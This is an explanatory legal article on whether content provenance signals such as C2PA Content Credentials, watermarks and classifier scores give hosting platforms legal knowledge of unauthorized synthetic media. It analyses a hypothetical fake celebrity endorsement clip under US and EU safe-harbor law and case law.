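# Does content provenance give platforms legal knowledge of unauthorized synthetic media?

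## What a platform can read from a file, and what the law means by knowing

Content provenance is the history of a digital file, including which device or program made it, when, and what people or software did to it afterwards. Companies that offer AI generators for images, audio and video increasingly attach a machine-readable version of that history to their output. People then upload these files to platforms, which are services that store and show what their users upload (statutes also call them hosts, hosting providers or intermediaries). Many laws protect a platform from responsibility for an upload unless it knows that the particular upload is unlawful and does nothing. It is not obvious whether a signed statement that an AI model produced a file gives the platform any of the knowledge these laws require.

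Synthetic media is any image, audio or video that an AI system generated or substantially altered. It is not unlawful in itself, and most of it harms nobody. The legal problem is unauthorized synthetic media, which uses a person's likeness or voice, or a protected work, without the permission the law requires.

Suppose a user types a request into a commercial video generator and gets back a 30-second clip in which a recognizable living singer recommends an investment. The singer never said this or agreed to it. The user uploads the clip to a large video platform. Nobody has complained yet and no employee of the platform has watched the clip, so anything the platform knows about it comes from software.

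### What the generator signs

The clip may carry Content Credentials, cryptographically signed metadata about a file's origin and edits. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry standards body, publishes the specification. Microsoft researcher Paquin (2025) writes that the company's Copilot attaches Content Credentials to everything it creates.

A single credential, or manifest in the technical documents, is a block of data that usually sits inside the media file. C2PA (2026), in version 2.3 of its technical specification, divides it into assertions (statements about the file), a claim that ties the assertions together, and a signature on the claim. For the singer clip the process would run roughly like this:

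1. The generator writes an assertion about how the clip came into being. For a wholly new AI file, C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) lists three items as the minimum: the time of creation, the name of the AI tool, and a code for the type of source. The code for pure AI output is "trainedAlgorithmicMedia".
2. The generator computes a cryptographic hash of the video, which is a short string that changes if anyone alters the data it covers, and stores that as a second assertion.
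3. The generator puts references to these assertions into the claim and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the finished manifest in the video file, and the user downloads the two together.

The source code in step 1 is more informative than a yes-or-no flag. It has a separate value for existing material that a model has augmented or corrected, such as a real photograph with AI imagery added, and another for a file that mixes several elements, at least one of which is AI output. If the user had started from genuine concert footage of the singer, the code should show that real material was used, but not whose footage it was.

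The signer is the company behind the generator, or more exactly whoever holds the private key, not the user who typed the request. The user's name need not appear anywhere, because the core standard leaves the identity of people to optional extensions. The company gets its signing certificate from a certificate authority, much as a website does, and C2PA keeps its own list of the authorities it trusts to issue these certificates.

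When the clip reaches the platform, software can recompute the hash and compare it with the stored one, test the signature against the public key in the certificate, and check that the certificate had not expired or been revoked. A manifest that passes the signature and certificate checks counts as "Valid". It counts as "Trusted" only if the certificate also traces back to an authority on the validator's trust list.

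All of this concerns the signer and the integrity of the data. C2PA (2025) states in its FAQ that validation does not determine whether the provenance data is true. At best, validating the clip would show that a known company's software recorded, at a given time, that its model made exactly this file. That is good evidence about the file, but the three required items do not include the singer's name or consent.

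The standard lets a generator include the user's prompt and any reference images in the credential, as "inputs" to the file. This is optional, and a company might have privacy reasons not to do it. If the generator included the prompt here, the platform's software could find the singer's name in it, next to the words about the investment. A platform with the prompt would know much more than that an AI model made the video, so an argument about the minimum credential would not automatically apply.

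If the user first trims the clip in an editing program that supports the standard, the program signs a new manifest that lists the trim as a human edit and keeps the generator's manifest as part of the history. If the program does not support the standard, the old hash no longer matches the new file, or the manifest may be lost.

### Watermarks and classifier scores

The generator can also hide a watermark in the picture or sound itself. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes an encoder that makes slight, hard-to-notice changes to the content and a decoder that can recover the hidden information even if someone has altered the file.

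Designs differ, but a watermark detector usually counts matching bits and compares the total with a cutoff. Suppose the generator hides a fixed string of 40 bits in every video. The decoder estimates each bit from features of the uploaded clip. An ordinary camera recording would match about 20 bits by chance, so 20 matches are not evidence of a watermark. Compression and cropping damage some of the bits in a marked clip, so requiring all 40 would miss too many. The operator therefore picks a cutoff in between, say 34, and the software returns "watermark found" at or above it, which makes a positive result a statistical finding that depends on the operator's choice of cutoff.

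Some watermarks carry no information beyond their presence. Others contain an identification number that software can use to fetch the original manifest from an online store after the file has lost its embedded copy. C2PA calls a credential with this kind of backup "durable". Combining a watermark with signed metadata is useful because the metadata is easy to lose and the watermark has no digital signature of its own.

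A platform needs the matching decoder to read a watermark, and it may not have it. Young and colleagues distinguish decoders that only a company's own staff can use, those it licenses to selected outsiders such as journalists or social media platforms, and public ones. They also warn against releasing decoders without extra safeguards, because an attacker can query one repeatedly. This caution matters legally because the singer clip might carry a working watermark that the platform cannot detect.

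A classifier is a model that has learned, from many examples of authentic and synthetic files, which features tend to go with each, so it does not need the generator to have marked the file. *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024), from NIST, the US standards agency, separates methods that record a file's origin from methods that detect synthetic content, and the detection group includes tools that use only characteristics of the content itself. The classifier takes in the clip and returns a score, typically between 0 and 1, and the platform chooses the score above which it will treat a file as synthetic.

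A score of 0.93 means a 93% chance that the clip is synthetic only if someone has calibrated the model on files like the ones this platform receives. The score also comes without a signer, a date or the name of a tool, so anyone checking it can do little more than watch and listen to the clip.

Content Credentials, watermarks and classifier scores are all origin signals, meaning machine-readable evidence of how a file came to exist. Platforms also use fingerprint matching, which instead compares a fingerprint computed from the upload with those of files that someone has already reviewed or reported. Young and colleagues recommend that a person look at potential matches, since different files can produce the same fingerprint. A match would connect the singer clip to an earlier decision about the same or nearly the same video, but the clip is new, so there is no earlier decision and no match.

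### The legal terms

Because the platform did not make the clip, a claim against it would usually be one of secondary liability, which is liability for helping or profiting from someone else's wrong. A safe harbor shields a platform from liability for users' content if the platform meets set conditions. If the platform lost the safe harbor, the singer, or whoever sues, would still have to prove a wrong and the platform's responsibility for it. The safe harbor matters a great deal in practice because it can end a case before the court reaches those questions.

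A platform has actual knowledge when it knows that a specific item is unlawful. If a moderator watches the singer clip, reads the singer's public denial, and understands that the clip is unlawful, the platform is about as close to actual knowledge as it can get without a court order.

Red-flag knowledge requires less than actual knowledge. A platform has it when it is aware of facts that would make it obvious to a reasonable non-expert that a specific item is unlawful, whether or not anyone at the platform drew that conclusion. For example, a moderator might read a caption in which the uploader boasts that the singer never agreed and that the investment does not exist. Even if the moderator did nothing, most people would see the problem without a lawyer.

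Willful blindness means deliberately avoiding confirmation of something one believes is probably true, and courts can treat it as knowledge. A manager who strongly suspects that the clip is a fraud and tells staff not to open the detector's report on it might be willfully blind, but one who never thought about the clip would not be.

Platforms ordinarily acquire knowledge through a notice, which is a complaint that identifies a specific item and explains why it is unlawful. In the singer's case, the platform has not received one yet. US copyright law does not make the safe harbor conditional on general monitoring, which means searching everything users upload for unlawful items. The EU rule is similar. Recital 30 of the Digital Services Act, an introductory paragraph reproduced in the law firm Hannes Snellman's *Recitals DSA 30*, rules out general monitoring obligations both in law and in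 practice but allows orders in specific cases.

### Three statutes and one clip

Section 512(c) is the US copyright safe harbor for hosting. The official text, in govinfo's *Title 17—Copyrights*, protects a platform from paying damages over material that it stores at a user's direction, on these conditions:

- The platform has no actual knowledge that the material is infringing and is not aware of facts or circumstances that make infringement apparent. If it gains either, it acts "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it.
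- It receives no financial benefit directly attributable to infringing activity that it has the right and ability to control.
- It responds expeditiously when it receives a proper notice.
- It has designated an agent to receive notices, has a policy of terminating repeat infringers in appropriate circumstances, and accommodates standard technical measures.

Section 512(c) requires a proper notice to, among other things, identify the work, give the location of the file, and state a good-faith belief that the use is unauthorized. A notice from the copyright owner that falls substantially short of these requirements generally does not count as evidence of knowledge. More important for the singer clip, knowledge and notice are separate conditions, so a platform can lose protection because of what it knows even if nobody has complained. The Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online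 Service Providers Under Section 512(c)* treats a notice as one example of how a platform comes to have actual knowledge. Origin signals could therefore matter even without a notice.

Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act has a similar structure and a wider reach. Under the wording in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter II*, a host is not liable for what a user stores if it has no actual knowledge of illegal activity or illegal content, or if it acts expeditiously to remove or disable access once it has that knowledge. In claims for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is also enough to end the protection. The law firm Freshfields explains that a notice gives the host knowledge or awareness if it provides the exact electronic location and sufficiently substantiated reasons. The firm also points to a "good Samaritan" clause, which lets hosts investigate voluntarily without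 risking the exemption for doing so. Running a classifier therefore does not by itself end a European platform's protection, though knowledge gained from the results could.

Article 6 covers more kinds of wrong than section 512(c). Section 512(c) covers only copyright, which protects songs and recordings but not a face or the sound of a voice as such. If the clip's soundtrack copies one of the singer's recordings, section 512(c) applies to that copying but not to the false endorsement. In the EU, "illegal content" covers breaches of EU law or of a member state's law generally, so a likeness claim, a copyright claim and an investment fraud can all come under Article 6.

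For many claims outside copyright, the relevant US law is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It protects platforms from most liability for what their users post and has no knowledge condition, so a platform that knows an endorsement is fake can still be protected. Its exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property, and courts have disagreed over whether a claim about someone's likeness falls under the intellectual property exception.

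### Where the question divides

"Does the signal give the platform knowledge?" packs together several questions that can have different answers for the same clip:

- What can a platform conclude from the signal? "An AI model made this video" and "the singer did not agree to it" are different propositions, and the safe harbors concern unlawfulness.
- How often is the signal right? A forged credential, a chance watermark match and a mistaken classifier score are different failures, and a signal that is often wrong makes very little "apparent".
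- Does a machine's reading count as the platform's? The detector's output may sit in a database that no employee has ever opened.
- Does the signal arrive? The metadata may disappear on the way, and the platform may not look for it.
- What must the platform do next? Possible duties run from removing the clip, through labeling it or having a person review it, to nothing at all.

Lawyers, rights holders and platforms tend to take one of three positions on this question. The first is that origin signals put a platform on notice, at least when they are reliable and the platform has read them, so it can no longer plead ignorance about the singer clip. The second is that the signals are evidence of how someone made a file, not of whether the file is unlawful, so reading them does not add to the platform's knowledge. The third is that the question is increasingly irrelevant, because Section 230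 protects platforms whatever they know, while newer statutes give them duties that do not depend on knowledge.

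## The case that origin signals put a platform on notice

A lawyer for the singer would probably begin by arguing that an origin signal is specific to one file. In US copyright cases, the safe harbor depends on what the platform knew about the particular upload in the lawsuit, as the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, held in *Viacom v. YouTube* (2012). Proof that a service is full of infringing files is not enough. But when the platform's software reads the Content Credentials on the singer clip, the platform gets a record about that upload, including which company signed it and when its model made the video.

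The platform may then do something with the record. If it shows "AI-generated" under the clip, it has told its viewers a fact about that video, and it would have a hard time persuading a court that it was unaware of the same fact. (Software may have added the label without any employee looking, which opens a separate argument about whose knowledge it is.)

The plaintiff must still show that the platform knew the clip was unlawful as well as synthetic. For this the plaintiff would rely on red-flag knowledge, which doesn't require the platform to have drawn that conclusion itself. Normally a video of a singer recommending an investment is decent evidence that the singer agreed to recommend it, since the singer had to stand in front of a camera and say the words. Once the platform knows that a model generated the clip, it no longer has that evidence. The plaintiff would argue that a non-expert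 could then infer that the clip is unlawful from the famous face, the sales pitch and the uploader's lack of any visible connection to the singer. This is the weakest step in the argument, since a singer can also license a synthetic performance.

The lack of a complaint is less of an obstacle, because a platform with knowledge can lose the safe harbor "regardless of whether any takedown request has been submitted", as the Eleventh Circuit has noted.

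In the US, this reasoning helps the singer only against copying, such as a soundtrack that reuses one of the singer's recordings. In the EU, it could also cover the fake endorsement itself.

No court appears to have held yet that a C2PA record or a generator's watermark gives a platform legal knowledge. Plaintiffs must therefore argue from cases about other marks and metadata, and the most useful one concerns celebrity photographs.

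### Mavrix v. LiveJournal

In *Mavrix Photographs v. LiveJournal* (2017), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled in a case against LiveJournal, a social media platform where users run themed communities. The most popular community, a celebrity news page called "Oh No They Didn't!", had 52 million page views a month in 2010. LiveJournal wanted advertising revenue from the page, so it hired one of the volunteer moderators, Brendan Delzer, to lead it full time.

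Users submitted posts to a queue, where moderators checked whether the news was fresh and relevant and looked for copyright infringement, pornography and harassment. The moderators published about a third of the submissions. Seven posts published between 2010 and 2014 contained twenty photographs belonging to Mavrix, a company that takes candid pictures of celebrities in tropical places and sells them to magazines. One set appeared to show that Beyoncé was pregnant. Some of the pictures had a generic watermark and others had one reading "Mavrixonline.com".

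Mavrix sued without ever sending a notice, and LiveJournal then removed the posts. The trial court ruled for LiveJournal without a trial, reasoning that it had no actual knowledge because Mavrix had not complained. The court also observed that Delzer did not know Mavrix had a website, so to him the named watermark was no different from the generic one.

The Ninth Circuit reversed, mainly for a reason that had nothing to do with watermarks. If the moderators were acting as LiveJournal's agents, then LiveJournal itself may have chosen and published the photographs, in which case the safe harbor for material stored "at the direction of a user" might not apply at all. But the judges expected the parties to fight about knowledge when the case went back, so they gave guidance on it:

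- On actual knowledge, a copyright owner who sends no notice gives up its most powerful evidence, but the question stays open. The trial court should also have asked what LiveJournal, through its agents, in fact knew about these posts. Mavrix had not yet been able to question the moderators, whose identities LiveJournal had kept from it.
- On red-flag knowledge, the jury or judge should decide whether a generic watermark, or one with Mavrix's web address, would make infringement objectively obvious to a reasonable person.
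- The trial court should not have used Delzer's ignorance of the website to suggest that he did not know of the infringement. A watermark, and particularly one with a company name, is "relevant to the knowledge inquiry".

The court did not decide whether the watermarks gave LiveJournal knowledge. It left that for trial.

The ruling still gives considerable help to a plaintiff with an origin signal. The court treated a mark inside the file as evidence of knowledge even though nobody had complained, and the platform's failure to recognize the name on the mark did not cancel that evidence. In a footnote, the judges also quoted a 1998 House committee report that gave "a standard and accepted digital watermark" as an example of the customary signs that count toward red-flag knowledge. That description closely matches what C2PA and the AI companies have been trying to build. But the judges also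 noted there that a trial court in an earlier case had declined to rely on the report, because it described a version of the bill that differed significantly from the one Congress passed.

The case also shows why specific evidence matters. Mavrix offered evidence, which LiveJournal disputed, that about 84% of the posts on the page contained infringing material. The Ninth Circuit considered that figure only when it discussed whether LiveJournal profited from infringement. On the question of knowledge, it told the trial court to focus on the twenty photographs.

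### A mark of ownership and a mark of manufacture

The court's first opinion, in April 2017, drew criticism within days. WILMap's *Is Bad News for LiveJournal Bad News for the DMCA Safe Harbors?* (2017), a commentary in Stanford's online collection on intermediary liability law, mainly objected that the judges had asked the wrong question. The test for red-flag knowledge is whether infringement would be immediately apparent to a non-expert, and a watermark can be relevant to that test but fall far short of meeting it.

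The commentary uses two examples to show that watermarks can mean different things. Stock photo agencies watermark their samples and give clean copies to paying customers, so a watermark on a stock photo implies a claim of copyright. Photographers who take "spy" shots of unreleased cars also watermark them, but at least some of them want people to share the pictures and use the mark to show who had them first. A moderator who saw "Mavrixonline.com" on a picture of Beyoncé would have to guess which kind of mark it was. The critic writes that the copyright claim would have been more plausible if Mavrix had added a copyright symbol or the word "copyright".

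The critic does not dispute the court's view of actual knowledge. LiveJournal's moderators were supposed to screen for infringement, so one of them may well have known that a particular picture was infringing, and a jury could reasonably hear evidence about it. A platform can therefore still acquire knowledge without a notice, and a mark on the file can help to prove it. But the criticism undermines the idea that an ambiguous mark can prove knowledge by itself. On red-flag knowledge, the critic seems to be right, since the court recited the "immediately apparent" standard and then left a jury to puzzle over unmarked copyright claims.

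A generator's mark is weaker evidence that a post is unauthorized than the watermark in Mavrix was. That watermark had the name of a company that was probably not the uploader, which at least hinted that the picture belonged to somebody else. The credential on the singer clip has the name of an AI company, and the natural inference is that the uploader is one of its customers, who may have made the clip and have every right to post it.

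US copyright law calls marks that assert rights "copyright management information." *House Report 105-551* (1998) describes this as information that identifies the work, its author or its copyright owner, or that gives the terms for using it. The three items C2PA requires do not identify an owner or any terms of use, but a fuller credential could. If the generator had recorded the user's prompt, with the singer's name in it, the platform's software would be reading something closer to the "Mavrixonline.com" watermark than to a mark that only shows where something was made.

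The other difference is that LiveJournal's moderators could see the watermarks, while someone who watches the singer clip, however carefully, will not see signed metadata or a hidden pattern. The Ninth Circuit, quoting Congress, said that an infringement must be apparent "from even a brief and casual viewing". The "AI-generated" label therefore matters a great deal to the plaintiff's argument, because it shows anyone who opens the page a fact that only software could otherwise detect.

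### Metadata nobody looked at

The closest recent US ruling on metadata is the Second Circuit's *McGucken v. Shutterstock, Inc.* (2026), and the platform won on the question of knowledge. Shutterstock runs a marketplace for stock images. Three contributors uploaded 337 photographs by Elliot McGucken, a professional photographer, without his permission, and Shutterstock licensed 165 of them for a total of $2,131.60. Its reviewers look at every image for 10 to 20 seconds before it goes on sale, but Shutterstock's software first removes the file's original metadata, and the reviewers see only the title, keywords and description that the uploader typed in.

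IP Update's *Provider’s degree of control affects DMCA safe harbor* reports that the appeals court agreed with the trial judge that Shutterstock had neither actual nor red-flag knowledge. In a passage quoted in *Pre-Publication Content Moderation Can Disqualify Services from the DMCA 512(c) Safe Harbor* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, the court said McGucken had cited nothing to suggest that any employee "ever reviewed the metadata (or lack thereof) associated with his images". The case went back to the trial court on other issues, including whether Shutterstock had the right and ability to control the infringement.

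Plaintiffs can argue that McGucken's case was weak because nobody had read the metadata, so a platform that reads Content Credentials on upload and displays the result is in a very different position. That reading is fair but limited, because the court was identifying a gap in one photographer's evidence. It did not need to decide what would have followed if a reviewer had read the metadata, let alone if only software had.

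### AGCOM v. Google Ireland

The EU's highest court has gone further and treated examining metadata as a way of acquiring knowledge. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Judgment of the Court in Case C-421/24* (2026), the Italian communications regulator AGCOM fined Google Ireland €750,000 in July 2022 over YouTube videos that promoted online gambling. Italian law forbids such promotion. The videos' creator was in YouTube's partner program, under which Google shares the revenue from the advertisements it shows before each video.

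kanzlei.biz's *EuGH* (2026), a page on a German law firm's site, reproduces the full judgment. AGCOM had found the videos on five channels and had ordered Google to remove 630 of them. A court in Rome sided with Google, holding that YouTube was a host and enjoyed the EU exemption. AGCOM appealed to Italy's Council of State, which asked the EU court whether the exemption applies to a platform that has this kind of partnership with an uploader.

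The Council of State was troubled by how Google admits creators to the program. Google requires a minimum number of subscribers and viewing hours, and it examines the channel's theme, its most viewed or newest videos, and metadata such as titles and descriptions, but it does not review every video.

The EU court reasoned that only a neutral host, one whose role is technical, automatic and passive, can claim the exemption. A platform stops being neutral if it knows or controls the content. It loses the exemption if its activity gives it knowledge of the essential content that a particular user has uploaded, even if it does not know everything on its service. Google's examination, "whether automated or carried out by natural persons", gave it that knowledge. Subject to the Italian court's check of the facts, Google could not reasonably have been unaware that the channels were mainly about gambling.

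The judges were interpreting the older e-Commerce Directive, from which the Digital Services Act took its hosting exemption. In *CJEU clarifies the limits of the hosting safe harbour for online platforms*, the law firm Matheson thinks the same interpretation may apply to the Act, since it keeps the language about knowledge and control.

AGCOM helps the argument that origin signals give platforms knowledge. The court put metadata on the list of things whose examination can give a platform knowledge, and it did not require a human reader. Cowper-Coles and Mountain (2026), two lawyers in London, conclude in *The hosting defence* that a platform cannot keep the hosting exemption merely because an automated system did the reviewing. They write that the processing may be attributed to the platform where it selects the criteria and determines what happens to the content. They base this partly on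 the Coyote System ruling of June 2026, which concerned control through algorithms.

AGCOM does not cover every platform that scans uploads for Content Credentials. The judges noted that Google examined partner channels in addition to running its standard checks on all videos. A scan for origin signals that runs on every upload looks like one of those standard checks. The judges also repeated that a platform does not take on an active role by using technology to detect content that may be illegal, and that a platform that learns of a specific illegal video by chance or from a third party keeps its exemption if it acts expeditiously.

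So it matters a lot who uploaded the singer clip. If an ordinary user did, AGCOM does not change the platform's exemption, and the only question is whether the signal made this one clip's illegality apparent. If the uploader is a partner whose channel the platform has examined, the platform may have no exemption for any of the channel's videos, and removing the clip quickly would not restore it. The plaintiff could then make the case without the credential, which would be only minor evidence.

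The metadata in AGCOM also differs from the metadata in a credential. Titles and descriptions indicate a video's subject, which was enough in AGCOM because Italy bans practically all gambling advertising. Anyone who knew the channels' theme had most of the information needed to know that the videos were illegal. A credential describes how a video was made. Synthetic video is generally lawful, so a platform that learns that a whole channel is AI-generated has not learned anything comparable about whether its videos are illegal.

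### Asking more of platforms that can see more

Some scholars want the law to change. In *To Host or Not to Host* (2025), van de Kerkhof notes that the wording of the EU exemption has barely changed since 2000, while platforms have changed enormously. They now make most of their moderation decisions automatically, and about 10 billion decisions enter the EU's public database every six months. Van de Kerkhof thinks courts should consider these changes when they apply the exemption. He argues that better tools will in fact make platforms aware of illegal content more often, and that a platform that has such tools and chooses not to use them may be negligent.

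Van de Kerkhof's argument is about moderation technology in general and does not discuss provenance data. But it fits provenance data fairly well, because checking a signature is simpler than judging whether a post is hate speech, and it leaves a clear record.

The legal basis is *L'Oréal v. eBay*, a 2011 EU case, under which a host loses its exemption from damages if it was aware of facts from which a "diligent economic operator" would have identified the illegality. Van de Kerkhof proposes that courts interpret diligence using the newer duties in the Digital Services Act. The act requires platforms to handle notices diligently, which could include considering information they already have, such as the uploader's history. It also requires them to suspend users who frequently post manifestly illegal content, so a platform should arguably be aware of what such users post next. Van de Kerkhof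 also cites the adviser to the court in *L'Oréal*, who would not rule out that a marketplace already knows about an infringing offer in October if the same seller had listed the same or similar goods in September.

Suppose the account that posted the singer clip had also posted two other fake celebrity endorsements, and the platform had removed both after complaints. The credential on the new clip shows that it too came from a generator. Under van de Kerkhof's approach, a court could well find that a diligent operator would have recognized the pattern, even without a complaint about this clip. That finding would rest partly on the credential but mostly on the account's history, and a new account making its first upload has no history.

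Van de Kerkhof acknowledges the obstacles and notes that most scholars think the exemption has not changed. The act forbids general monitoring duties, and its recitals keep the new diligence duties separate from liability. An adviser to the EU court also wrote in the YouTube litigation that what counts is what the provider actually knew, not what it would have known had it been diligent. Van de Kerkhof responds that the proposal targets platforms that are grossly negligent or act in bad faith, and that careful ones would keep their protection.

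These objections mostly concern platforms that could have looked and did not. They have much less force against a platform that has read a credential, because there is no need to guess what a more diligent operator would have found. The act's "good Samaritan" clause also does not protect a platform that finds something illegal and leaves it up. The plaintiff's remaining difficulty is showing that the credential revealed enough. In *YouTube and Cyando* (2021), the EU court held that a notice must let a platform see that content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. If a credential has to meet a similar standard, the one on the singer clip falls short, because the platform would still have to find out whether the singer had agreed.

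## The case that origin signals are not knowledge of anything unlawful

Platforms treat this missing fact, whether the singer agreed, as decisive. The credential proves that an AI model made the clip, but making a video with an AI model is legal, so a platform that reads the credential learns nothing about whether the clip violates anybody's rights. Most US safe-harbor rulings and some civil-liberties groups support this view. The Electronic Frontier Foundation and Human Rights Watch filed briefs on YouTube's side in *Viacom International, Inc. v. YouTube, Inc.* (2012), the Second Circuit case about knowledge of specific infringing items.

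The practical worry is that platforms would remove too much speech. If an AI label on media showing a famous person counted as knowledge, a cautious platform would take down parodies, licensed advertisements and authorized translations along with the frauds, because it could lose the safe harbor by leaving any of them up.

In 1998, a Senate committee considered a similar problem, in which someone comes across a photograph during a "brief cataloguing visit" to a website. The committee thought a provider could not be expected to determine whether the photograph was still under copyright, whether the site had a license, or whether the use was fair use, the US rule that permits some copying without permission. Much of the later case law applies this passage to new kinds of clues.

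### Suggestive names and on-screen credits

Perfect 10 published an adult magazine and ran a subscription website with about 5,000 pictures of models. Some of the pictures appeared on other people's websites, so it sued CWIE, which hosted websites, and CCBill, which processed payments for them.

In *Perfect 10, Inc. v. CCBill LLC* (2007), the Ninth Circuit rejected Perfect 10's notices. Perfect 10 had sent 22,185 pages of pictures and web addresses without the sworn statement that the statute requires. Nine months later it sent a spreadsheet, also unsworn, and then sworn answers that referred back to the spreadsheet. The judges refused to combine these into one valid notice. They reasoned that users can lose their content or accounts over an accusation, and that if it is wrong, "speech protected under the First Amendment could be removed".

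Perfect 10 also pointed to red flags in arguing that the companies had not properly enforced their policies against repeat infringers. Some of the sites they served had names like "illegal.net" and "stolencelebritypics.com", and others offered passwords to paid sites. According to the summary in *Ninth Circuit Opinion in Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), on Eric Goldman's blog, the court held that the names were not red flags because they might be marketing. A site that sells racy pictures may call them stolen to make them more enticing. According to Internet Library, an online collection of case summaries, the court's test for the password sites was whether anyone could see that a site was helping its visitors to infringe. The passwords might have been out of date, or part of a promotion by the owner.

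Under CCBill, therefore, a provider does not have to find out whether a suspicious clue is true. So even a boastful caption on the singer clip might not give a platform knowledge, although a caption saying that the singer did not consent to this particular video is much more informative than a website's name.

The Ninth Circuit applied the rule to a video platform, Veoh, in *UMG Recordings, Inc. v. Shelter Capital Partners LLC* (2013). From 2006, Veoh's software blocked exact copies of any video it had already disabled. In 2007 Veoh adopted a filter from Audible Magic that compared each soundtrack with fingerprints copyright owners had supplied. About nine months after it began filtering new uploads, Veoh ran its older videos through the filter and removed more than 60,000 of them. Universal Music Group (UMG) called this too little, too late, but it had never identified a specific infringing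 video to Veoh before suing.

UMG mainly argued that Veoh must have known its music was unauthorized because it hosted a lot of music and had no license from any major label. The court pointed out that plenty of music was on Veoh lawfully, including videos from SonyBMG. It added that if hosting copyrightable material with a general awareness of misuse counted as knowledge, the safe harbor "would be rendered a dead letter".

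The evidence in Shelter Capital that most resembles an origin signal was on-screen text. Some videos that users had copied from MTV and other channels still showed the artist, song title and record label. UMG argued that Veoh should have used this information to find and remove unauthorized videos. The Ninth Circuit disagreed, because this would create the duty to investigate that CCBill had rejected and would conflict with section 512(m), which keeps the safe harbor from depending on monitoring. It could also lead Veoh to remove lawful videos. The minimum Content Credential does not even suggest who owns a recording, as an on-screen credit does.

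The court thought a sufficiently specific message from a user could still give Veoh red-flag knowledge, though not actual knowledge, since an outsider might be wrong about the copyright. One user had emailed Veoh to complain that it had rejected his video while leaving up plenty of other infringing material, and had named another user who posted it. The email did not help UMG because it had no evidence that Veoh left the material up after receiving the email.

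### Percentages and emails

The Ninth Circuit first decided Shelter Capital in 2011, then withdrew that opinion and wrote a new one adopting the account of knowledge that the Second Circuit had since given in the YouTube case. In that case, the media company Viacom sued over tens of thousands of clips. Its lawyers argued that red-flag knowledge should require less specific information than actual knowledge, because otherwise the red-flag provision would be redundant.

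The court reasoned from the statute's removal requirement. A platform with knowledge keeps its protection by promptly removing "the material", which it can do only if it knows which material to remove. Both kinds of knowledge must therefore concern specific items. The red-flag provision still has a separate effect, because it covers a platform that knew facts making an item's unlawfulness obvious but did not conclude that the item was unlawful.

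In the YouTube case, the court held that even estimates of widespread infringement were not enough, standing alone, to justify a trial on whether YouTube knew of particular infringements. Employees had estimated that 75–80% of YouTube's streams contained copyrighted material. Credit Suisse, which was advising Google, had estimated that more than 60% of the content was "premium" copyrighted material and that only 10% of this was authorized. If so, more than 54% of YouTube's content was unauthorized (0.6 × 0.9), and a clip picked at random was more likely to be infringing than not.

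Some internal messages did justify sending the case back. In 2006 YouTube co-founder Jawed Karim listed well-known shows whose clips were on the site and recommended removing "blatantly illegal" content. In 2005 the founders had discussed whether to keep a CNN clip of the space shuttle, and Steve Chen expected that if CNN objected, they would get a letter in two weeks and take the clip down. A jury could have found knowledge from messages like these only if they concerned clips in the lawsuit. On remand the trial judge ruled for YouTube again, and the parties settled in 2014.

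The Second Circuit also held that willful blindness can count as knowledge under the safe harbor. But under section 512(m), general awareness that infringement may be happening does not create a duty to look for it. A platform that believes most AI-made celebrity endorsements are fraudulent, and makes no special effort to check them, is in roughly the same position as YouTube was with its estimates.

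### The employee who recognizes the song

Unlike UMG, the record labels that sued Vimeo, another video platform, had evidence that the platform's staff had liked many of the videos, commented on them or featured them on the site. The trial court thought a jury could find red-flag knowledge where an employee had seen at least part of a video that played all or nearly all of a recognizable song.

In *Capitol Records, LLC v. Vimeo, LLC* (2016), the Second Circuit held that an employee's viewing of a video containing a recognizable copyrighted song was not enough to prove red-flag knowledge of infringement. The reasonable person in the red-flag test has no expertise in music or copyright law. The employee might have watched for only a few seconds, or only to check for obscenity. A song that is famous to one generation may be unknown to another. An employee who did recognize the song might not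 be able to tell infringement from a parody that qualifies as fair use. And "[e]ven an employee who was a copyright expert cannot be expected to know" whether the user had a license.

The labels objected that this made red-flag knowledge almost the same as actual knowledge. The court accepted that red-flag knowledge might be a very small category but thought it was real, because an employee may know facts that make infringement obvious and never think about what they mean. The safe harbor does not protect a platform in that situation.

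The Second Circuit settled two further points that help platforms:

- The copyright owner has to prove the platform's knowledge, because a platform cannot reasonably produce statements from everyone it ever employed to show that none of them knew.
- Suspicion does not create a duty to investigate. Vimeo checked the pictures in videos for infringing films and did not check the soundtracks for music. The court did not see why checking one thing voluntarily should oblige Vimeo to check another. A platform that reads Content Credentials in order to label AI videos could say the same about using them to look for stolen likenesses.

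When *Capitol Records v. Vimeo* came back in 2025, 281 videos were still in dispute, and this time Vimeo did not contest that its employees knew the videos contained copyrighted music. The labels still lost because they also had to show that the employees knew facts that made it obvious the music was unlicensed and the use was not fair use. *512(c) Helps Vimeo Defeat the Record Labels. It Only Took 15 Years*, on Eric Goldman's blog, points out that a platform nominally has to prove all of the safe harbor's roughly dozen elements, so it matters that the court put the burden for this one on the plaintiffs.

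On licensing, the labels relied partly on a 2008 letter in which EMI, their parent company, listed 173 videos and demanded that Vimeo remove all its music. The court noted that EMI could have granted licenses afterwards, and that some uploaders said it had. Vimeo had also run a store since 2011 where users could buy licenses for some music. An ordinary person might have guessed that many of the videos were unauthorized, but that did not make it obvious that any particular video was.

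On fair use, the judges looked at a Supreme Court case about Andy Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince. More than 40 copyright and art-law professors had supported fair use in that case, about 18 intellectual property professors had opposed it, and the Justices had split 7–2. The court reasoned that if experts disagreed this much, the answer could not have been apparent to Vimeo's employees. The Second Circuit reheard part of the Vimeo case in September 2025, but only on whether the labels had given up a separate argument, so the ruling on red flags stands.

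### Diligent operators in the EU

In *L'Oréal v. eBay* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice held that even a neutral host can lose its protection from damages if a diligent operator would have recognized the illegality from the facts the host knew. L'Oréal, the cosmetics company, had sued eBay over listings for counterfeits, free testers it had supplied to shops, and products it had meant for sale outside Europe.

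It does not matter whether the host became aware through its own investigation or a complaint, although an imprecise or poorly supported complaint does not automatically make the host aware. The judges also held that a court cannot order a marketplace to actively monitor all its customers' data to prevent future infringements.

The ordinary person in the Vimeo cases has no special knowledge of music or law, but the EU's diligent operator presumably knows its own business, including which frauds are common on its service. The EU test is therefore somewhat easier for a plaintiff to meet.

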